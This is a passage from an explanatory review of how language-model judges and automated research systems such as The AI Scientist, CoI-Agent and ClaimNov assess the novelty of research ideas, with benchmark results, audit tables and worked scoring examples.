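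Longer reasoning made little difference either. The judges lost at most seven points when their reasoning effort was reduced from high to low, and GPT-5.4 gained six on single human ideas. If a judge's main problem is deciding how new an idea must be to count as novel, longer reasoning may only produce more arguments for whichever verdict it reaches.

### Five grades of novelty

Judges do worse still when they have to grade novelty on a scale. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built RINoBench, a set of 1,381 research ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. Reviewers in those years scored each paper's novelty, and the researchers averaged the scores and converted them into grades from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). They kept only papers whose reviewers' scores differed by at most one point. The judges saw each idea along with the titles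 and abstracts of about 25 papers its authors had cited.

GPT-5 did best of seven models, with an F1 score of 17.2 out of 100, averaged over the five grades. Random guessing would score about 18, given how many of the 277 test ideas have each grade. GPT-5 also missed the correct grade by 0.93 on average, while a judge that always answered 3 would miss by 0.86. None of the models correctly gave any idea the lowest grade.

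The models mostly answered 3 or 4, which RINoBench penalizes heavily. A judge that ranked all the ideas perfectly but used only the middle of the scale would still score badly. The reviewers' scores are also imperfect, because reviewers rated "novelty and significance" together. The results are therefore compatible with the better scores in the ICLR 2026 test, where the judges only had to separate the extremes.

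### Good reasons and a wrong verdict

GPT-5's written justifications on RINoBench were much better than its grades. They covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. Coverage was high partly because GPT-5 made many more points than the reviewers did, but few of its points were unfounded.

Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, found the same mismatch in six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the best of which scored 17.1. They suspected that the models contain better information about novelty than their grades express, and designed a method to extract it:

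1. The model reasons about the idea using verbal descriptions of the five grades, without numbers.
2. When the reasoning ends, a simple classifier reads the model's internal activity and predicts the grade. The researchers had trained this classifier on RINoBench's 1,104 training ideas.
3. The predicted grade goes into the model's text, and the model writes a justification for it.

They tested the method on nine open models and compared it with several ways of prompting and with further training. On average, it scored 22.3% higher than the best alternative for each model, and it used the extreme grades more often. The best score was 25.2, from Gemma 3 27B.

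Schopf and colleagues conclude that a judge's expressed verdict differs from its latent belief. The evidence supports a weaker claim. The classifier found information that the grades didn't reflect, but its score of 25.2 is only about seven points better than random guessing, so either there was little such information or a simple classifier couldn't extract most of it. A list of reasons also doesn't determine a grade, since two reviewers can agree that an idea combines two known methods and still disagree about whether that deserves a 2 or a 4.

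### Questions that only the judges found surprising

Judges can also disagree systematically with experts. In June 2026 Sinhahajari and colleagues, whose prompt required five research questions from each model, tested this on 50 sets of background papers. Two experts and two judges decided whether the question that a published paper had pursued or GPT-5.5's best one was less obvious:

| | Preferred the paper's question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
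|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the sets, but an expert and a judge agreed on only 22% to 40%. The set-up may explain part of the judges' preference. GPT-5.5 had five attempts and only its best counted, so random variation in a judge's scores would favour GPT-5.5.

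The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions sounded as if they addressed a gap but stayed too close to the background papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro could detect this when asked to rate, on a separate scale from 0 to 3, how closely each question was tied to its sources. It gave the papers' questions an average of 0.47 and GPT-5.5's an average of 1.35. But it didn't take this closeness into account when it judged how obvious the questions were.

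### A penalty for citing earlier work

A judge may rate an idea as less new because it cites the work it builds on. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, noticed this in a pilot with three starting ideas. One of their systems had to name a source for each change it made to an idea, while a rival revised ideas without searching the literature. The judge repeatedly treated the citations as evidence that the first system's ideas were old, and preferred the rival's bolder, unchecked claims. In one case, it objected that the first system's main hypothesis had already been reported in a paper "which B cites itself".

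Three starting ideas are far too few to estimate how common this is, and some of the objections may have been correct. But if developers select ideas with such a judge, they will reward systems for leaving out their sources, as the "Semantic Resonance" proposal did.

Li and Chen then ran a larger test of a related problem. They took 26 early versions of research ideas and paired the authors' real next version of each with a rewrite that a model had produced without tools. A judge that saw only the text rated the authors' version more novel in 19 pairs and the rewrite more novel in 3. In the other 4, its choice depended on the order of the two versions. A judge that searched the literature for each claim preferred the authors' version in only 13 pairs and the rewrite in 9.

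The authors had made specific claims in a crowded field, so the search often turned up similar work. Several of the rewrites made claims too vague to match any paper, and these passed unchallenged. Li and Chen propose that a judge record such claims as unsupported. That would stop vague claims from passing, but a search won't find a match for a truly new claim either, so the judge would still have to work out whether it found nothing because the claim is new or because it is vague.

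### Is novelty too subjective to judge?

Experts often disagree about novelty too, so a model that disagrees with them hasn't necessarily made a mistake. According to figures that Li and Chen cite, reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues agreed on only 56% of rankings of ideas, when coin flips would give about 50%. For complete papers at two conferences, agreement was 66% and 72%.

Several studies even find that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other:

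- In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored the quality of 50 proposals and their scores had a correlation of 0.56. The three best judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average.
- In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people gave the same answer as each other in 44% of comparisons between ideas, and the same answer as a judge in about 64%. Most of the disagreements involved ties, and directly opposite preferences were rare.
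- In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 matched people's choice of the more original idea in 43 of 60 cases, leaving out ties.

Other results are weaker. Yu and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between their judges' ratings and experts' ratings. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Luna with three doctoral students on 20 ideas. The correlation was 0.68 for novelty relative to the papers supplied and 0.50 for novelty relative to the wider literature. The first figure is expected to be higher because the comparison is limited to a closed set of papers, but 20 ideas are too few to be sure of the difference.

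Subjectivity is therefore a good reason not to expect perfect scores, and it weakens the evidence from the 50 research questions. It explains much less in the two ICLR tests, where the judges did poorly on ideas that the experts had largely agreed on. Schopf and Färber's limit on disagreement removed almost half of the 6,410 papers they had collected, and Sternlicht and colleagues kept only papers whose reviewers didn't contradict one another about originality.

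The subjectivity of novelty doesn't excuse inconsistent choices between the same two ideas either. If GPT-5.4 picks idea A under one prompt and idea B under another, at most one choice can be right. Even if there is no right answer, a judge with a consistent standard should pick the same idea both times. The prompts do ask slightly different things, because reviewers can be wrong about which idea is more novel. But for this difference to explain the 67 reversals, GPT-5.4's own judgment would have to differ from the reviewers' on nearly half of the pairs.

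### Newer judges

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all six main judges in the ICLR 2026 test with newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and the GPT-5.6 models are also out of date. Sternlicht and colleagues chose older judges partly because models trained after the conference might have its reviews in their training data.

The newest models may well be better judges, but this needs testing because recent results are mixed. Opus 4.6 clearly improved on Opus 4.5 at judging single ideas, but GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.1. A developer who switches to a newer judge can at least check its stability without expert labels by giving it the same pairs of ideas under several reasonable prompts and counting how many verdicts change.

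## How do automated research systems check that an idea is new?

Most automated research systems check an idea by searching for earlier papers and asking a language model whether any of them is too similar. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) audited these checks and found that some rejected more than half of a set of ideas that researchers later pursued. The two best checks rejected nearly every disguised copy of a published paper and few new ideas. However, in a small sample that people examined, both missed most of the ordinary repeats of earlier work.

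### Search, compare, accept or reject

The AI Scientist, the system that runs experiments and writes papers, checks each idea before it starts the experiments. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe the procedure:

1. A language model reads the idea and writes a query for Semantic Scholar.
2. The search returns up to ten papers with their abstracts.
3. The model gives a verdict or writes another query, for at most ten rounds.
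4. It should reject the idea if it has found a paper that "significantly overlaps" with it, and accept the idea if enough searching has turned up no such paper.

The prompt tells the model to be "a harsh critic for novelty" but doesn't define a significant overlap. It also says that a query works best if the model can recall a paper's exact title or authors. That helps with papers the model can already recall, but finding unfamiliar ones matters most in a novelty check. If ten rounds pass without a verdict, the system rejects the idea.

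CoI-Agent, an idea generator from Alibaba described in *Chain of Ideas* (2024), has a much more lenient standard. Its model rejects an idea only if it and an earlier one "can be considered identical". After a rejection, the generator gets the matching paper and tries again. If the search returns nothing, the idea passes, so a failed search counts as evidence of novelty.

The agent that Si and colleagues built compares an idea with the ten most relevant papers one at a time, and drops it if the model labels any of them equivalent. If the model wrongly labels a paper equivalent in 5% of comparisons, and these errors are independent, the rule would reject about 40% of new ideas. In the original study, though, this check and a feasibility check together removed only about 1% of proposals. The proposals that passed included "Semantic Resonance", which closely followed a 2023 paper.

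Some systems don't filter out ideas that aren't new. In a survey of 17 systems, Liu and colleagues found that the second version of The AI Scientist searches the literature while it develops an idea but never judges whether the idea is new. A person picks which idea to run. Another system, Robin, ranks its candidates against one another, with novelty as one of five criteria, and discards none of them.

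### Ranking papers by aspects of the idea

A model that sees ten papers on the right topic can still miss one that uses the same method as the idea being checked. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, tried to fix this by changing how the search ranks papers. Their checker searches for keywords, likely titles and similar passages, then keeps the 100 papers whose embeddings are closest to the idea's. A language model ranks these by application, purpose, mechanism (how the method works) and evaluation, putting papers that match the idea on all four first. The top ten go to a judge, along with 15 expert-labelled examples.

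In the owl example, the model proposed switching turbines off on alternate nights and recording the calls, which bat researchers had done for years. Ranking papers by general relevance might fill all ten places with work on owls and wind farms, while ranking them by aspects is more likely to include the bat studies, because their mechanism matches the proposal's.

Shahid and colleagues compared their judge's prompt with two others on 32 ideas, using the same ten papers per idea for all three. Their prompt agreed with the experts on 26 ideas, Si and colleagues' prompt on 25, and The AI Scientist's on 15. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59, 0.52 and 0.05 respectively. The AI Scientist's prompt produced no verdict on 18 ideas, and these counted as rejections. The lead over Si and colleagues' prompt is only one idea. The same experts labelled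 the examples and the test ideas, which favours Shahid and colleagues' prompt.

In a second test, the full checker rejected 52 of 58 ideas that weren't new. It rejected only 8 when papers were ranked by general relevance, and only 3 with keyword search alone. This supports ranking by aspects less strongly than it appears to, because the two rankings shared about eight of their ten papers on average. Either the other two papers nearly always determined the verdict, or something else differed between the runs. The test also included no new ideas, so a checker that rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

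The checker also defines novelty loosely. An idea counts as new if it differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation, so a known method with a new evaluation can pass. *Human-LLM Compound System for Scientific Ideation through Facet Recombination and Novelty Evaluation* (2024) describes a tool that responds to a rejection by suggesting three variants, each replacing one of these aspects. The replacement might improve the idea, or only make it different enough from the closest paper to pass.

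Splitting an idea into parts can also help when papers use different names for the same thing. A biology system in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) extracts the intervention, target, measured outcome and organism from a research question, generates synonyms, and searches for combinations of the intervention and the target. If the intervention is noise and the target is owls, four names for noise and five for owls give twenty searches. One of these could well be "acoustic disturbance" with "raptor", which would lead to the county ecologist's study.

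### Checking one claim at a time

A proposal usually makes several claims, and it can still be new if one of them is not. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, describe a system for peer review that extracts up to three contributions from a paper and searches for each in three phrasings. It compares the paper's full text with up to ten candidate papers per contribution. A model then decides whether each candidate can refute the claim to novelty, cannot refute it, or leaves the matter unclear.

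In a system built by Zhang and colleagues, a language model that says an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty has to quote a passage from each paper. A program looks for the quotes in the texts and changes the verdict to "cannot refute" if it can't verify them. This keeps invented evidence out of the report but also discards some correct refutations. The researchers accept this loss because they think a false refutation harms authors more than a missed one. They warn that "cannot refute" means only that the system found no conflicting paper within its search. They have run the system on more than 500 ICLR 2026 submissions but have not yet measured its accuracy. Because it can't reliably read formulas, it may miss an old equation in new notation.

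The system in *pAI/MSc* (2026) starts by treating the central claim as already known and searches for evidence of that, much as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did. It labels each claim open, partly known, known, or known in an equivalent form. If a claim gets either of the last two labels, the system must reformulate it or show that the earlier result doesn't cover it.

### Four sets of test ideas

To audit a novelty check, researchers need ideas that are known to be old or new. Liu and colleagues created these by controlling which earlier papers each check could see. They replaced every system's search with a fixed pool of papers, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge in every check that relies on a language model. There were four test sets:

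- *380 disguised papers.* The researchers took 95 machine-learning papers that first appeared after March 2026, when the judge's training had already ended. Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each as a proposal in four ways. The mildest version only changed "we did" to "we will". The hardest started from a different problem, renamed the method and dropped the specific numbers. Each pool contained the source paper and up to 19 similar ones, so a check should reject the proposal.
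- *400 later-realised ideas.* Sonnet 4.6 wrote 3,000 ideas based on 30 papers from 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 then compared each idea's contributions with papers from before and after the cutoff. An idea qualified if later papers had established at least one of its contributions and the earlier papers had established none. A check should accept these.
- *160 disputed contributions.* These are proposals based on ICLR submissions from 2022 and 2023. In each case a reviewer had objected that an earlier paper already contained one of the contributions. A check should find that paper, but it shouldn't reject the whole proposal for that reason alone.
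- *100 hybrids.* Each is a later-realised idea to which Sonnet 4.6 added one contribution from an earlier paper. A check should accept the proposal and name the paper.

The results on the first two sets were as follows. The OpenNovelty row is for a simplified version that the auditors built. This version compares abstracts and rejects a proposal only if earlier work refutes every contribution.

| Check | Disguises rejected (of 380) | Disguises rejected after removing the source | Later-realised ideas rejected |
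|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| OpenNovelty style | 379 | 38 | 11.5% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

ClaimNov is the auditors' own check. Two other checks, ScholarEval and a keyword filter called ARC, rejected none of the ideas that were later realised, but ScholarEval caught no disguised ideas and ARC caught few (85).

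### Taking the source away

The first column alone isn't useful evidence, because a program that rejects everything would also score 380. For the control in the second column, the researchers removed the source paper from the pool and ran the check again on the same proposal. The proposal is now new relative to the remaining papers, so if the check still rejects it, the source paper can't be the reason.

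When the copied paper was unavailable, the check from Si and colleagues still rejected 359 of the 380 proposals, so its perfect score had little to do with finding that paper. This would have been easy to miss, because the check named the right source for 379 proposals when the source was available. It could apparently identify the closest paper, but it would have rejected most proposals because of the next closest one anyway.

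Later-realised ideas can't provide this control by themselves, because a check that rejects more disguises than later-realised ideas may be reacting to some other difference between the two sets, such as how the proposals are written. Removing the source avoids this problem because it changes the correct answer while the proposal's text stays the same.

The 96% is also far higher than the 1% of proposals that Si and colleagues removed in their own study. The audit used a newer judge and pools full of closely related papers, and either could explain the difference. A check's rejection rate in one system therefore doesn't reliably predict its rate in another.

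CoI-Agent probably did well largely because its check counts an idea as not new only if there is a near-identical paper. The AI Scientist's check used the same judge, but its prompt instructs the judge to be harsh and to count any significant overlap against an idea. This fits the finding that novelty judges' verdicts change with the prompt.

Suppose a system generates 1,000 ideas, of which 250 copy published papers, and its search always finds the source. At the audit's rates, The AI Scientist's check would leave about 360 new ideas and no copies, while CoI-Agent's would leave about 720 new ideas and 8 copies. The AI Scientist's stricter check makes sense only if running an experiment on a copied idea is far worse than losing a new one.

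### ClaimNov, step by step

ClaimNov breaks a proposal into claims but judges it as a whole:

1. *Extract the claims.* GPT-4o-mini, a small model, lists one to four contributions and gives each a type: problem, methodology, resource (such as a dataset) or result. It does the same for the abstract of every paper in the pool.
2. *Retrieve similar claims.* For each claim, the program uses embeddings to find the closest claims of the same type, at most one per paper. It takes 10 from a small pool and up to 40 from a large one.
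3. *Rate the coverage.* GPT-4o-mini rates how far each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage). The program converts a level into a number from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4.
4. *Combine the ratings.* The program sorts these numbers from highest to lowest and takes a *rank-discounted mean*, in which each match counts half as much as the one before it.
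5. *Judge the profile.* Sonnet 4.6 reads the claims, their closest matches, the ratings and up to eight abstracts. It rejects the proposal if one paper has the same core problem and the same core approach.

If *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on are the sorted numbers, the coverage of a claim is

a = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

Suppose a claim has three matches, at levels 5, 3 and 1. The levels convert to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The weighted sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.25 and the weights add up to 1.75, so the coverage is 1.25 / 1.75, or about 0.71, and the novelty is about 0.29.

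The program then takes a weighted average of the coverage of all the claims, with weights of 0.4 for problems, 0.3 for results, 0.2 for methodology and 0.1 for resources. If the claim above concerns methodology, and the proposal's only other claim is a problem with a coverage of 0.25, the average is (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.4 × 0.25) / 0.6, or about 0.40. The proposal's novelty score is 1 minus this average, or about 0.60.

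If one paper covers a claim completely and the other nine matches are unrelated, the formula gives a coverage of only about 0.50, even though that one paper is enough to show that the claim is old. The final judge can still recognize that the claim is old because it reads the individual ratings, not the combined score.

In one worked example from Liu and colleagues, the proposal was a hard disguise of a reinforcement learning paper, "Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization". Its novelty score was 0.52, in the middle of the scale. But the source paper matched three of the proposal's four claims at level 4, and the judge rejected the proposal and named the source. With the source removed, the judge accepted the proposal. Liu and colleagues also looked for a cut-off score that would separate new claims from old ones, but found no good one.

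They then changed parts of ClaimNov to see what each contributed. When the judge read the eight closest abstracts instead of the claim profile, it caught slightly more disguises (373 of 380) but rejected 11.8% of the later-realised ideas. When one central claim that was already known was enough for rejection, the check caught all 380 disguises but rejected 56.8% of the later-realised ideas. So the profile mainly prevents false alarms, and only if the judge considers the claims together.

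### Proposals with one old part

The disputed contributions and the hybrids test whether a check can identify an old part without throwing out the rest:

| Check | Proposals from accepted ICLR papers rejected | Hybrids accepted (of 100) | Hybrids accepted with the old paper named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| AI Scientist v1 | 53% | 18 | 0 |
| CoI-Agent | 10% | 76 | 0 |
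| OpenNovelty style | 8% | 83 | 64 |
| ClaimNov | 3% | 91 | 18 |

ClaimNov was best at keeping these proposals but poor at identifying the old part, even though checking claims is supposed to help with that. It accepted the hybrid and named the right paper in only 18 of 100 cases. A plain keyword search using the whole proposal ranked the right paper first in 74 cases. Combining that ranking with ClaimNov's verdicts raised the number of cases with both a correct verdict and the right paper from 18 to 67.

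Part of the problem is the first step, extracting claims, because ClaimNov can't match a claim it hasn't extracted to an earlier paper. In 39 of the ICLR disputes, the contested contribution was a resource, but ClaimNov extracted a resource claim in only 12 of them.

The ICLR labels are also unreliable. When people checked 100 of the disputes, only 40 had both a genuine objection and the right earlier paper, so a check that didn't name the listed paper often wasn't wrong. The hybrids are better evidence because the researchers knew which paper they had added.

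### Copies are easier than ordinary repeats

Researchers write a disguised paper to match its source claim for claim, but a model that repeats earlier work by accident will often produce a looser match. Liu and colleagues had people examine 60 generated ideas, one person per idea, and the best checks did much worse on these than on disguised papers.

Of these ideas, 45 came from the later-realised set. The annotators confirmed 28 as new and judged that earlier papers in the pool had already done the other 17. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 60% of the 400 later-realised ideas were new. When a check rejected one of the others, the rejection was correct, but the audit counted it as a false alarm.

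| Check | New ideas rejected (of 28) | Old ideas rejected (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 24 | 17 |
| AI Scientist v1 | 11 | 11 |
| CoI-Agent | 0 | 2 |
| ClaimNov | 2 | 0 |

A language model had matched each of the other 15 ideas to an earlier paper. The annotators agreed that 9 of them were old. A version of ClaimNov that always retrieved ten matches per claim rejected only 1 of the 9. The same judge, when given abstracts instead of the claim profile, rejected 7 of the 9, but also rejected 3 of the 6 ideas that the annotators considered new.

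These samples are tiny, and experts often disagree about such cases. Still, the samples suggest that ClaimNov's 97% rate applies to copies and that its rate for ordinary repeats could be far lower. The claim profile may prevent false alarms partly by making the judge less likely to reject anything but a close copy.

### From a fixed pool to the open literature

In the audit, every check received a pool of papers that already included the right one. A deployed system first has to find that paper among millions. If its search finds the paper 80% of the time, a check that catches 97% of copies when the right paper is in the pool would catch about 78% overall.

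When the researchers enlarged the pools for 40 of the source papers from 20 papers to about 200, ClaimNov still caught all 40 of the mildest disguises, but it caught 28 of the hardest, down from 35. CoI-Agent caught 35 of the hardest in the larger pools, but it also rejected 8 after the source paper was removed, compared with 1 for ClaimNov. The largest pools in the audit, used for the later-realised ideas, held 400 papers.

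ClaimNov's lead over CoI-Agent is also less certain than it looks from the percentages. CoI-Agent wrongly rejected 15 ideas that were later realised, compared with 6 for ClaimNov, but 14 of the 15 came from the same 2025 paper. Ideas based on one paper resemble one another, so these 14 errors are closer to one mistake than to 14 separate ones. When the researchers grouped the ideas and disguises by the paper they came from, they found no statistically significant difference between the two checks.

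Sonnet 4.6 wrote the disguises and the later-realised ideas and was also the judge, so it may have treated its own writing differently from other text. With two judges from other companies, the claim profile still reduced false alarms, but ClaimNov caught fewer disguises. All the test papers are about AI, and the weights, which count a new problem twice as much as a new method, may be wrong for other fields.

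The audit mostly tested single verdicts, whereas systems such as CoI-Agent generate another idea after each rejection. If a generator keeps producing old ideas and the check independently misses each with a probability of 20%, there is a 67% chance that one passes within five attempts. Liu and colleagues piloted such a loop with 40 starting ideas, but ClaimNov rejected 3 of them and CoI-Agent rejected 1, too few to show how repeated attempts change the ideas that get through.
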